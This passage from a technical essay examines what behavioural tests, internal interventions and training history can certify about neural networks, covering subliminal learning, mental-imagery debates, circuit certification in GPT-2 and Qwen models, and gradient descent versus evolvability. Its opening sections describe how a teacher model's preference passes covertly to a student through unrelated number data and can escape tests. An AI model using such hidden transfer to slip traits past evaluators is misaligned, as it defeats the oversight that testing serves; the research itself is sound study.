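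Cloud's team found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. A smaller experiment with handwritten digits shows why the starting weights could matter. The teacher and student networks each have ten outputs for the digits and a few auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student then learns only to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. In the version by Li and colleagues, the student classified 75.2 per cent of real digits correctly when it had the same starting weights as the teacher. With different starting weights, it classified 9.5 per cent correctly, about what guessing would give.

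An idealised case with one small training step for each network explains the result:

1. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights during its step on the digits.
2. Let J be a table of how much each auxiliary output changes with each weight. The teacher's auxiliary outputs have moved by about Jd.
3. A student with the same starting weights differs from the teacher by this amount. One step towards matching the outputs changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged.
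4. The overlap between this change and d is η‖Jd‖², which is never negative. The student's step therefore can't oppose the teacher's, and to first order it can't make digit recognition worse.

With different starting weights, the gap between the outputs is no longer Jd, and the argument fails.

Real training takes many steps. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the digit experiment with 100 random seeds and measured whether each step towards matching the auxiliary outputs would also improve digit recognition. They found that 78 per cent of steps would, although the overlap between the two directions was tiny. When they removed the part of each step that would improve digit recognition, the students' average accuracy fell from 55.3 to 10.1 per cent, but their progress in matching the auxiliary outputs looked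 the same, so a test of those outputs would have missed the difference.

The students with different starting weights weren't functionally equivalent before training, so this isn't a pure case of hidden differences between equal functions. It does show that starting weights can determine what a model learns from the same data. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) provides further evidence that accidental features of the weights matter. Adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights strengthened the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in one language model and 1.3 in another.

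However, a student can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained small Pythia language models on numbers generated by teacher models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97 per cent of students ended with a stronger preference than any control, and the median increase among these was 35 percentage points. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points. When students instead learned from the teacher's full probabilities, coming from the same model gave no consistent advantage.

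Some of the signal is also visible in the data. Tang and colleagues built sequences that copied only how often the teacher used each number, and these sequences retained 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models. A tester with enough of the teacher's output could therefore detect part of what it passes on.

Whether the effect appears also depends on how the model is trained and tested. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to fixed weights, but Tang's team found it with all the weights trained. In one of Nief's experiments, a student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same opening instructions as training, and in 12.9 per cent without them. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent, so a test without those instructions would have missed most of the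 change.

### Whether this is still behavioural testing

These tests mostly measure the outputs of a changed copy of the system. These outputs depend on the original's function, its parameters and the method of change. The proof that no behavioural test can distinguish A from B assumes that both networks produce the same record. It doesn't apply here because the networks may produce different records after further training. We can call this a behavioural test, but it tests the model together with its training procedure rather than the model's function alone.

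A tester who knows the design of the two-weight model and the learning rate can use such a test to find the sizes of the weights. Suppose one step moves the product from 1 to 2.0002. The update formula then gives a² + b² = 100.01. Since ab = 1, one weight is 10 and the other is 0.1, or one is −10 and the other is −0.1. If the tester didn't know the learning rate, a small step would reveal only that rate multiplied by a² + b².

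Some differences remain hidden even after further training. If we rotate the hidden layer of a linear network and adjust the output weights to compensate, the outputs stay the same. Plain gradient descent preserves this relationship at every step, so the original and rotated networks will still give the same outputs after any amount of training on the same data.

The tests also require different kinds of access:

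| Test | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Put new examples in the prompt | ordinary queries |
| Fine-tune through a provider's service | permission to submit training data and query the result |
| Fine-tune with a chosen method, as Vafa and colleagues did | a copy of the weights |
| Add noise or vary single weights, as Braun and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues did | a copy of the weights |
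| Train a student from the teacher's starting point | a copy of the starting weights, or a service that trains from them |

Putting examples in the prompt changes a model's input but not its parameters, so functionally equivalent models must respond identically, however much they seem to learn from the examples. A provider's fine-tuning service does change the parameters, but the tester may not know how. Nief and colleagues focused on models with public weights because OpenAI's service doesn't disclose its fine-tuning procedure.

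Random sampling can guarantee a limit on faults here too, if the tester draws training tasks instead of inputs and trains a fresh copy of the model on each. The limit applies only to tasks from the same source and the same training procedure. Changing the learning rate, for example, can change the result, since the lopsided model almost exactly reached its target at a rate of 0.01 but missed it by 9 at a rate of 0.1.

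## What internal measurements and interventions can certify

A tester who has the network's weights can record its hidden activations, or set some of them and see how the output changes, without retraining the network. Psychologists seldom have this access to the people they study, and a 1970s dispute about mental imagery depended on how much they could learn without it.

### Pictures or propositions

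When someone imagines the letter R, the mind might hold something like a picture, with points arranged in space. Or it might hold propositions, which are abstract statements about the letter's lines, lengths and angles, in the same format it uses for verbal information. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour can't show which of these the mind holds. An experiment always tests a representation together with the processes that use it, and different processes can make two different representations produce the same behaviour.

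Anderson's proof describes a theory of the mind by three processes. Encoding, E, turns a stimulus into an internal representation. Transformation, T, turns one representation into another. Decoding, D, turns a representation into a response. Now suppose that a function f translates every representation in this theory into a rival format, and that we can always translate back. A rival theory can then work as follows:

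1. To encode a stimulus, apply E and then f.
2. To transform a representation, translate it back, apply T, and apply f again.
3. To respond, translate the representation back and apply D.

After every step, the rival theory's representation is the translation of the original theory's, so both always predict the same response. If corresponding steps also take the same time, the two theories predict the same reaction times.

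In one of Anderson's examples, people decide whether a tilted letter is normal or mirror-reversed. A pictorial model rotates a grid of filled and empty squares in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored letter. A propositional model lists the letter's lines and angles, and changes the number for its orientation in the same small steps. If each step is 5°, both models take twelve steps for a letter tilted by 60°. The propositional model never has to translate anything back into a picture, so it isn't obviously more complicated than the pictorial one.

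The same trade-off exists in neural networks, for example when we rotate a linear network's hidden layer and adjust the next weights to compensate.

### The replies to Anderson

The proof needs a reversible translation. If the propositions left out some of the distances in the picture, nobody could recover the picture from them, and the proof would guarantee nothing. Anderson stated this condition and thought that a complete description of a picture would meet it. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, called the assumption of an invertible relation one of five fallacies in the argument, and maintained that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

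Zenon Pylyshyn, a leading critic of pictorial theories, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, calls two theories weakly equivalent if their mechanisms produce the same outputs from the same inputs. To be strongly equivalent, they must also agree on, among other things, the steps by which the mind produces the behaviour. Reaction times can be evidence about those steps. If one theory used a separate equation to calculate reaction times, while in another they followed from the number of operations, psychologists would prefer the second, even if both predicted the times correctly. Pylyshyn adds that a claim about hidden steps can be true or false even if nobody yet knows how to test it.

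This gives a reason for preferring some theories, but it doesn't refute the proof, because Anderson's rival theory has a matching step for every step of the original. Reaction times could separate the two only if we knew independently how long each operation takes. Anderson accepted that parsimony and efficiency might narrow the choice. Preferring the simpler theory may be reasonable, but its simplicity doesn't show that it is correct. Anderson answered both critics in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

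Anderson allowed that decisive physiological data could settle the question, though such data seemed unlikely. Neuroscientists have since found considerable overlap between the brain structures involved in imagery and in perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* describes this as awkward for propositional theories but says there is a strong case that it doesn't strongly support pictorial ones. A brain measurement does little to decide between the two theories if both can accommodate the result.

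### The distance to the nearest falsifying mechanism

An experimenter working on an artificial network can choose which parts to set and which to record. In each trial, the experimenter sets some parts, lets the network run and records others. He et al. calculate which claims such an experiment can certify and how many trials it needs. The claim might be that a certain set of units carries the answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A falsifying mechanism is any mechanism for which the claim is false.

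The calculation uses the KL divergence, which here gives the average evidence from one trial in favour of the true mechanism θ over an alternative θ′. If Pₐ(θ) stands for the probabilities of the possible results of a trial of type a, and wₐ for the share of trials of that type, the *information distance* is

D*(θ) = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ wₐ KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ],

where the sum runs over the types of trial and θ′ ranges over the falsifying mechanisms, including limiting cases. In other words, the experimenter picks the best mix of trials, and D* is the evidence per trial against whichever falsifying mechanism is then hardest to exclude.

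If D* is zero, some mechanisms that make the claim false produce records arbitrarily similar to those of the true mechanism. Any rule that asserts the claim with probability at most α when it is false must then also assert it with probability at most α when it is true, however many trials the rule uses. This extends the argument about networks A and C to experiments that use internal measurements or interventions.

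If D* is above zero, a rule that is sure to assert the true claim eventually needs at least ln(1/α)/D* trials on average:

1. The rule always ends by asserting the claim under the true mechanism, but does so with probability at most α under any falsifying one.
2. To separate two mechanisms this well, a record must contain average evidence of at least ln(1/α).
3. Whatever mix of trials the experimenter uses, there are falsifying mechanisms against which the average evidence per trial is at most D*, or as close to that as we like.

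Suppose the claim is that a success rate exceeds 0.9, and the true rate is 0.94. The nearest falsifying rate is 0.9, the distance is about 0.0102, and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.0, so the experimenter needs at least 293 trials on average. If the true rate is 0.91, the minimum rises to about 5,230. That is about eighteen times as many trials for a gap a quarter as large, because the number of trials needed grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap.

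He and colleagues also prove that an experimenter who doesn't know the mechanism in advance can approach the minimum cost by adjusting the mix of trials as results arrive. But this holds only as the error level, α, approaches zero. In one of their simulations, the average cost was 4.65 times the minimum at an error level of about 5 per cent, and came within 7 per cent of the minimum only at an error level of e^(−3000).

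### What one internal recording adds

The theory exactly describes two networks that differ inside but behave identically in a certain test. Each has four units that are either on or off and update simultaneously, with random errors. In one, the *recurrent* network, every unit reads the other three and switches on if an odd number of them were on. In the other, a chain, unit 1 is random and each later unit copies the one before it.

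The tester sets unit 1 and reads an output two updates later, from unit 1 in the recurrent network and unit 3 in the chain. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the starting values of the other units. The information distance for this test is therefore zero. The two networks still differ in *integrated information*, which one theory identifies with consciousness. Roughly, it measures how much of a system's influence over its own states depends on the connections between its parts. The recurrent network has 0.28 bits and the chain has none.

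Suppose the experimenter also sets units 3 and 4 and records unit 2 after one update, with a 10 per cent chance that the recording is wrong. The table shows how often unit 2 appears to match the starting value of unit 1.

| Starting values of units 3 and 4 | Recurrent network | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| equal | 74% | 66% |
| different | 26% | 66% |

In the chain, unit 2 copies unit 1 and ignores the rest. In the recurrent network, unit 2 reverses its response when units 3 and 4 differ. If the recurrent network is the true one, a trial gives average evidence of 0.016 when units 3 and 4 start with equal values and 0.329 when they start with different values. With equal numbers of both kinds of trial, the average is 0.172, and the evidence reaches ln 20, or odds of 20 to 1, in about 17 trials, the figure He and colleagues report. An experimenter who always started units 3 and 4 with different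 values would need about nine. Recording all four units reduces the number to about four.

These small numbers come from comparing two fully specified networks. Certifying that a network has a property means ruling out every mechanism that lacks it, which takes much more data. In another four-unit network, certifying that integrated information exceeded 1.004 bits took a median of about 39,000 recorded updates, even though the experimenters knew the wiring and recorded every unit.

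The match between the two networks also depends on reading the output after exactly two updates. But for any network of this type and any delay, some feed-forward network gives the same outputs after that delay. We can build it by giving each update its own copy of the units, so that information only moves forward. Reading outputs at a single delay therefore can't certify that a network is recurrent.

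A claim can also be true by a wide margin and still be hard to certify. To calculate integrated information, we compare many ways of cutting the network. The rule that selects the cut uses a different quantity from the one we report, so a tiny change in the network can switch the cut and make the reported value jump. Near one such jump, the claim that the value exceeds 0.5 bits is true by a margin of 0.39 bits. But the claim's information distance falls towards zero as the network approaches the jump, because slightly different networks falsify the claim. Circuit size behaves in the same way.

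### Which parts carry the answer

A *circuit*, in this work, is a set of internal parts that carries the information a network needs for a task. The test is an *interchange intervention*:

1. Run the network on a "donor" input and record the activations of the chosen parts.
2. Run it on a "base" input, but replace those parts' activations with the recorded ones.
3. Count a success if the network gives the answer that belongs to the donor.

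The circuit size is the number of parts in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9.

He and colleagues trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to say whether a sequence of six binary digits contained an odd number of 1s. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy. At a success threshold of 0.9, ten networks had a circuit of two units, nineteen had a circuit of three and one had a circuit of four. The base and donor digits have the same correct answer half the time, so a circuit can reach 0.9 overall with only 0.8 success when the answers differ.

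They also tested GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. The parts were *attention heads*, the units that make up a transformer's attention. The prompts were sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". In the donor prompt, Mary gives the drink, so the answer is "John".

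| Model | Accuracy | Best pair of heads | Best three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

GPT-2 small differs greatly from the other models, since its best pair succeeds less than half the time. The differences between seeds are smaller. Seeds 49 and 343 need a third head at a threshold of 0.95 because their best pairs reach only about 0.91, and they would need it even at a threshold of 0.91. In four of the five seed models, the best pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 10, and in the fifth the heads are in layers 8 and 9. A head's position within its layer doesn't matter, because reordering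 the heads doesn't change what the model computes. The five seed models may therefore use much the same circuit with different reliability.

### Why sufficiency is cheap and minimality is dear

An experimenter can certify that some set of at most k parts suffices by finding one successful set, or witness. The main danger is luck. If thousands of sets fall just short of the threshold, a few will appear to pass it on a small sample. He and colleagues imitated the usual practice of testing every candidate on the same 100 prompts and accepting the claim if any estimate passed. When the best set was actually half a percentage point below the threshold, they accepted the false claim 38 per cent of the time. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16 per cent.

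Their *witness certificate* averages the evidence over the candidates and certifies the claim once the average reaches 1/α. With K candidates, one good set needs roughly K times as much evidence as it would alone. Evidence from separate trials multiplies, so this adds only about ln K to the logarithm of the evidence required. Multiplying the evidence for all the candidates instead adds a penalty for estimating the success rate of every useless set. The table compares the two methods in a recurrent network with 42 candidate sets and a threshold of 0.9.

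| Success rate of best set | Theoretical minimum | Witness certificate, median | Product certificate, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 293 | 1,280 | 5,840 |
| 0.91 | 5,230 | 22,500 | 165,000 |
| 0.9025 | 85,600 | 328,000 | 3,330,000 |

A large model has too many sets to list, so the experimenter searches for promising ones, then tests them on new prompts. If the successful set is the j-th that the search proposes, the extra logarithm can be ln(j(j + 1)) instead of ln K. With K = 10²⁶ possible sets, ln K is about 60, while ln(j(j + 1)) is about 2.5 for the third set proposed.

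To show that no smaller set suffices, the experimenter has to test every smaller set, but each test can be very short. If a set's true success rate were 0.9 or more, two failures in a row would have a probability of at most 1 per cent, so two failures are enough to exclude it at the 5 per cent level. Testing many sets doesn't require a stricter level. If the claim is false, at least one smaller set has a true success rate of 0.9 or more, and the experimenter would wrongly accept the claim only by excluding that set, which has a probability of at most 5 per cent.

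But minimality takes many trials to check, even at two per set, because the number of sets grows quickly with their size. A model with 336 attention heads has 56,280 pairs, which take at least 112,560 trials, and about 6.3 million sets of three, which would take more than 12.5 million.

### Audits announced in advance

He and colleagues applied these methods to seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters, in 16 combinations of model and task. The tasks were the sentences about names, recalling a country's capital, and multiple-choice questions. For each combination they searched for good sets of heads, estimated the success rates in a pilot study, and recorded 14 claims with predictions of how much testing each would need. They then tested the claims on new prompts, skipping any predicted to need more testing than their limit allowed.

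Of the 224 claims they recorded, they tested 223 and certified 220. Each certificate took between 32 and about 45,000 interventions, and 89 per cent of these counts fell within the predicted 80 per cent range. A certificate limits the chance of error for one claim only, so a 5 per cent level would allow about 11 false certificates if all 223 claims were false. Every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample of at least 5,000 prompt pairs, so it is unlikely that many of the certificates are false.

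They also certified lower limits on circuit size, and in six of the 16 combinations these met the upper limits at a threshold of 0.9. Three models from the Qwen2.5 family recalled capitals with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but their circuits differed in size:

| Parameters | Exact circuit size | Trials: this many heads suffice | Trials: no single head suffices | Trials: no pair suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
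| 0.5 billion | 3 | 100 | 800 | 114,148 |
| 1.5 billion | 2 | 132 | 800 | not needed |
| 3 billion | 3 | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 |

The small number of interventions needed for the sufficiency claims doesn't include the search. The 220 certificates used about 340,000 interventions in total, but finding the candidates and running the pilot studies took about 8 million. Those earlier interventions were on stored activations, so each probably took less compute than a live one.

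The certificates cover a specific kind of success on prompts from a specific source. The chosen heads made the model prefer the donor's answer to the base's while the rest of the model processed a nearly identical prompt. This shows that the heads carry the difference between the two answers, but not that they could perform the task alone. The experimenters exchanged only attention heads, and only at the last position in the text, so the finding that no pair of heads suffices does not rule out that a head and some other component would.

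### Parts missing from the record

Even one unrecorded unit can bring back the ambiguity of a purely behavioural test. Suppose an experimenter can set all four units of a network like the recurrent one above, but can record only three of them, after a single update. The fourth unit's new value can't affect the other three until the next update, so the record contains no information about how reliably that unit works. In one of the examples, the same data are consistent with any value of integrated information from 0 to 1.13 bits.

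However many trials are run, a valid 95 per cent interval must be at least about 1.02 bits wide on average. It must include each of the two extreme values at least 95 per cent of the time, because either could be the true value, so it must include both at least 90 per cent of the time. The extremes are 1.13 bits apart, which gives a minimum average width of 0.9 × 1.13 bits. The largest possible value for a four-unit system is only 1.21 bits.

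Waiting for a second update solves the problem for one missing unit, since its value then influences the others, but with two missing units, longer recordings may never be enough. He and colleagues give each unit a *fidelity*, from 0 for a unit that ignores its inputs to 1 for one that never makes an error. In networks where every unit reads all the others, the recordings depend only on the product of the missing units' fidelities. Fidelities of 0.40 and 0.80 give the same recordings as 0.50 and 0.64, because both pairs multiply to 0.32.

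Setting one of the missing units to a chosen value just once breaks this symmetry. But in the example, the probability of any recorded result then differs by at most 1.8 percentage points between the two pairs of fidelities, so the experimenter would need many trials to tell the pairs apart.

### Several explanations for one network

Complete access to a model's internals doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Suppose three hidden units each copy the same input digit, and the output follows the majority. Replacing the value of one unit doesn't change the output, but replacing the values of any two does. The circuit size is exactly 2, but each of the three possible pairs qualifies as the circuit. Further experiments can't narrow this to one pair, because all three do qualify. In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, the smallest set was unique among the heads tested, and in each seed model only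 one of the 10,296 possible pairs passed the threshold of 0.9.

Identifying a network's algorithm is also difficult. In *Everything, everywhere, all at once* (2025), Méloux, Maniu and colleagues ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable, and He and colleagues cite the paper as a warning that several explanations can fit the same network. They also cite a 2025 paper by Sutter and colleagues as a warning that *causal abstraction* can be too permissive. This method pairs each intermediate value in a proposed algorithm with a part or pattern of the network's activations, then checks whether changing one has the same effect as changing the other.

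A wrong algorithm can pass both behavioural and intervention tests, even on a very small network. One such network has two hidden units that hold the inputs x and y, each 0 or 1, and it returns 1 only if both are 1. Someone proposes that it first computes d, which is 1 only if the inputs differ, and then returns 1 only if x is 1 and d is 0. This algorithm gives the right output for all four pairs of inputs and also passes the intervention tests. For example, when x = 1 and y = 0, d is 1 and the output is 0. Setting d to 0 changes the algorithm's output to 1. Setting d to 0 in the network while leaving x alone means changing y to 1, which also changes the network's output to 1. The other cases match as well, because x and y together determine d, and x and d together determine y.

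This is the same problem as Anderson's reversible translation, and interventions don't remove it if the experimenter may use any translation. One response is to allow only simple translations. If every intermediate value must correspond to a single unit or a weighted sum of units, the proposed algorithm fails, because neither unit, nor any weighted sum of the two, gives d. But this limit is an assumption that the experimenter brings to the test.

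Pylyshyn distinguishes theories that claim only that a set of rules predicts behaviour from theories that claim each rule corresponds to something separate inside the system. He suggests that evidence for the stronger claim could come from adding or removing individual rules. In the small network, we can switch off y by holding one unit at 0, but to hold d at 0 we have to make y equal to x, whatever x is. A certificate for an algorithm therefore has to state which translations and interventions it allows.

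## Where the comparison between genomes and network weights fails

An experimenter who sets hidden units uses information that is unavailable to selection in Valiant's model. The model still suits purely behavioural tests. Many genomes can produce the same responses, just as many weight settings compute the same function, and a score based on outputs has the same expected value for all of them, so a high score can't show which representation produced it. But a tester often also knows how a system came about, and because genomes and weights have different histories, the same test can justify different conclusions about them.

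### Averages and individual examples

Valiant makes selection depend only on overall performance because the relationship between genotype and phenotype may be extremely complicated, and evolution has no mechanism for identifying which mutation would correct a particular mistake. In a neural network, the relationship between weights and output is an explicit formula, which training differentiates to find how each weight affected the error on each example.

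This advantage is smaller than it looks when training averages over many examples. Let N(x) be the network's output, y the correct answer and w one of the weights. With the loss ½(N(x) − y)², the average gradient is

E[N(x) · ∂N/∂w] − E[y · ∂N/∂w],

where E is the average over inputs. The correct answers appear only in the second term, which is the correlation of y with a function that the network itself supplies. One correlational query per weight is therefore enough, as *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* (2024) points out. By Feldman's equivalence, if such averages are only approximate, gradient descent can't efficiently learn any class of true-or-false functions that selection couldn't also evolve, given the same input distribution and suitable mutations. Gradients are still much quicker to obtain. One pass gives a correlation for every weight, perhaps a billion of them, while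 selection has to score a new variant for each.

Parity shows what the averaging costs. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that a network trained with noisy gradients has an error rate of at least

½ − (J/σ)(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise, m is the number of examples in each average, and J is the total length of the gradients when the same network trains on random labels. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For parity functions of 50 variables, C is 2^(−50). If J/σ is 100 and each gradient averages over all inputs, the error is at least 48 per cent, barely better than guessing.

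When each update uses one example, m is 1 and the bound no longer limits anything. Abbe and Sandon prove that *stochastic gradient descent*, which updates the weights after each example or small batch, can then learn parity and anything else an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Their proof constructs a network whose starting weights make training carry out the steps of that algorithm. The starting weights don't depend on the target.

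Larger batches can work too, if the arithmetic is precise enough. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, consider batches of b examples and gradients rounded to multiples of ρ. If bρ is below 1/8, training can imitate any method that learns from individual examples. If bρ² is above a certain logarithmic factor, training can do no more than statistical queries allow. For a batch of 1,000, gradients accurate to about 13 binary digits are enough to recover a single example from the averages:

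1. Ask what share of the batch begins with a certain string of bits. The true share is a multiple of 1/1,000, so rounding a sufficiently accurate answer gives the exact number of matching examples.
2. If several examples match, add a bit to the string, choosing 0 or 1 in proportion to how many examples have each, and repeat with a new batch.
3. If exactly one example matches, the share of the batch that matches the string and also has a 1 in a given later position is either 0 or 1/1,000. These shares spell out the rest of that example.

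About 55 examples recovered in this way would probably identify a parity function of 50 variables.

These proofs rely on networks that nobody would use in practice. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries*, call the network that learns parity "highly synthetic", and cite strong experimental evidence that parity is hard for standard networks to learn. They also argue that the theory of statistical queries doesn't fully explain this difficulty. The theory allows the worst possible errors in the averages, whereas the errors in stochastic gradient descent come from the random choice of examples.

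Barzilai and Shamir prove that two-layer networks trained by standard stochastic gradient descent can't learn certain periodic functions, a continuous relative of parity, from any polynomial number of examples. Their proof uses the idea that the weights follow a random walk. For a single hidden unit, each update adds a multiple of the input to the weights. If the average gradient is close to zero, these additions point in nearly random directions, and so does their sum. With 10,000 input dimensions, the alignment between the weights and the one direction the function depends on stays at around 0.01.

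Stochastic gradient descent's use of individual examples matters to a tester even for tasks that don't involve parity. In Valiant's model, a variant that corrects its response on a share q of conditions gains 2q in performance. With a tolerance of 1/128, selection can't reliably favour a correction that affects less than about 0.4 per cent of conditions, although one may survive by chance as a neutral mutation. Stochastic gradient descent has no such threshold. An example that makes up one in a million of the training data still produces its own update, so a network can learn a special response to very rare inputs. A random test would need about three million draws to have a 95 per cent chance of including such an input.

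### Where training starts

Valiant requires evolution to succeed from every starting representation, because each phase of evolution has to begin where the last one ended. He also defines a weaker version, *evolvability with initialisation*, in which all targets share one fixed starting point.

The weaker version makes conjunctions with negated variables evolvable over uniform inputs. Suppose the target is "x₁ and x₃, but not x₂". The organism starts with the empty conjunction, which is always true and has a performance of −3/4. Adding x₁ to it raises performance to 1/4, while adding an irrelevant x₄ instead raises it only to 0, and adding x₂, which is wrong, only to −1/4. If selection always takes the best variant, it adds only correct terms until it reaches the target. It might never find an improvement if it starts from a long conjunction full of wrong terms.

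In *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), Kanade, Valiant and Wortman Vaughan later proved that any successful evolutionary process can be converted into one that works from every starting point and never falls much below its initial performance. The conversion redesigns the representations and mutations, so it doesn't help a process that is already stuck.

Neural networks have no such guarantee. In *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024), the target is the parity of all d inputs, each +1 or −1. A two-layer ReLU network learns it perfectly in a polynomial number of steps if each hidden weight starts at +1 or −1, chosen at random. If the weights instead start from a Gaussian distribution, the paper proves that noisy gradient descent does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps. Statistical queries can't explain this failure, because with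 only one possible target, a learner needs no queries to identify it.

Weights of +1 and −1 work because each hidden unit's weighted sum already determines the parity of the inputs, apart from a sign that depends only on the unit's weights. With four inputs, the sum is 4, 0 or −4 if an even number of inputs differ in sign from their weights, and 2 or −2 if an odd number do. The output layer only has to combine these sums. Gaussian weights destroy this pattern, but adding very small Gaussian errors, of order 1/d, to the +1 and −1 weights does no harm.

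A developer who knows the starting weights has evidence about the finished network that no test record contains. This matters especially for a fine-tuned language model, whose starting weights encode what it learned in earlier training. A test that covers only the fine-tuning task reveals little about what the model could do before fine-tuning.

### Fresh samples and reused ones

Selection in Valiant's model always uses new experiences. Kanade and colleagues note that their results would not change if all the variants in one generation shared a sample. But network training usually repeats the same examples many times, and even one repetition can matter.

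Take a single unit σ(w·x) with weights that start at zero, and train it to increase yσ(w·x) with step size η. The first step gives

w = ησ′(0) · y · x.

A second step on the same example adds

ηy · σ′(ησ′(0) · y · |x|²) · x.

The correct answer y now also appears inside σ′, so the update can depend on y², y³ and higher powers. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) uses this example to show how training can go beyond correlational queries. *Survey on Algorithms for multi-index models* (2025) also treats reuse as a transformation of the labels.

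Training on each example twice can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) studies targets that depend on only a few directions in a d-dimensional Gaussian input. Suppose only one direction matters, z is the input's component in that direction, and the target is z³ − 3z. Standard training on fresh examples then needs on the order of d² examples to begin to find the direction. Taking two steps on each example reduces this to about d(log d)². For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 48,000 examples instead of a million. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) finds a similarly large gap between training with and without reuse when batches are large.

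Repetition doesn't help in the same way with parities of a few variables, which Arnaboldi and colleagues list among the exceptions. If y is always +1 or −1, then y² is 1 and y³ is y, so the higher powers add no information.

Reusing test data weakens the conclusions a tester can draw. Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 inputs, adjusts it in response to the score, and repeats this on the same inputs until the hundredth version agrees with a reference on every one. Each failed test has 10,000 possible scores, and each new version can depend on all the earlier scores, so as many as 10,000⁹⁹ different versions might have reached the hundredth test. The formula for a search through N candidates then guarantees only that the model disagrees with the reference on at most about 9 per cent of the distribution, compared with 0.03 per cent for a model tested once on new inputs. This is a worst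 case, but the tester can't tell from the test record how far the developer was from it.

### Which of the equivalent weights training reaches

A genome is a string of discrete letters, so a mutation changes it in discrete steps, whereas network weights that compute the same function can form a continuous curve, such as the positive pairs with ab = 1 in the two-weight model. Training can move the weights along this curve while the outputs stay nearly the same, and two common features of training favour one part of it.

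Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the two-weight model, a² − b² measures how unequal the weights are, and it is 99.99 for the pair 10 and 0.1. If decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ, it multiplies this difference by (1 − ηλ)². With ηλ = 0.0001, the difference halves about every 3,500 steps, while the training data keep the product close to its target. The weights end up equal, with a product of 1 − λ instead of 1, so decay also changes the function a little.

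The other is the noise in the gradients. When the error on an example is e, one step of gradient descent gives exactly

new a² − b² = (1 − η²e²x²)(a² − b²).

Small steps therefore make the weights more equal unless the error is zero. If the training labels contain random mistakes, the errors never disappear and the weights keep moving towards balance even after the network has learned the task. With η = 0.01, x = 1 and an average squared error of 1, the difference halves about every 6,900 steps.

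A tester who knew that such training had run for long enough could infer the sizes of a and b from the function alone. Braun and colleagues' results on weight noise offer some support for this approach in larger linear networks.

The inference fails for networks D and E, which both compute 3·ReLU(x). Weight decay favours equal incoming and outgoing weights for each hidden unit. Once the units are balanced in this way, the squared weights add up to 6 in both networks, so the penalty is the same, even though D's units contribute 1 and 2 to the slope and E's contribute 1.5 each. Weight decay can also affect which function a network learns, as it did in the experiment with brackets, so a tester can't assume that it changes the weights without changing the function.

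### Copies that a tester can restore

Anyone who has a network's weights can copy them exactly, alter the copy and compare it with the original. Biologists can sequence and edit genomes, and clone some organisms, but they can't return an animal to the exact state it was in before an experiment. Some tests are therefore much easier to do on networks. A tester can ask a thousand copies the same question without earlier attempts affecting later ones or, if the system has memory, restart it before each sequence of inputs, as an exhaustive test of Moore's machines requires.

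Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, use this freedom to train language models. They add random noise to a model's weights, score the altered model, and subtract the same noise to recover the original. They don't have to store the noise, because they can regenerate it from the random seed. Rounding may leave tiny errors after the subtraction, so a tester who needs the exact original should keep a copy.

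Someone who can only query a company's model lacks most of these advantages, although separate conversations may at least start from the same state.

### Learning from a single score

*Evolution strategies* are training methods that, like selection in Valiant's model, use only the scores of altered copies. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, each round has four steps:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add different random noise to each copy's weights.
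2. Let each copy answer the training questions, and give it one overall reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its rescaled reward, average the results, and add a small multiple of the average to the original weights.

In Valiant's model, one variant becomes the next representation, whereas here all 30 copies contribute to the next set of weights. Copies that perform poorly move the weights in the direction opposite to their own noise. The average of these contributions is a rough estimate of the gradient, although the method never calculates how a weight affects an output.

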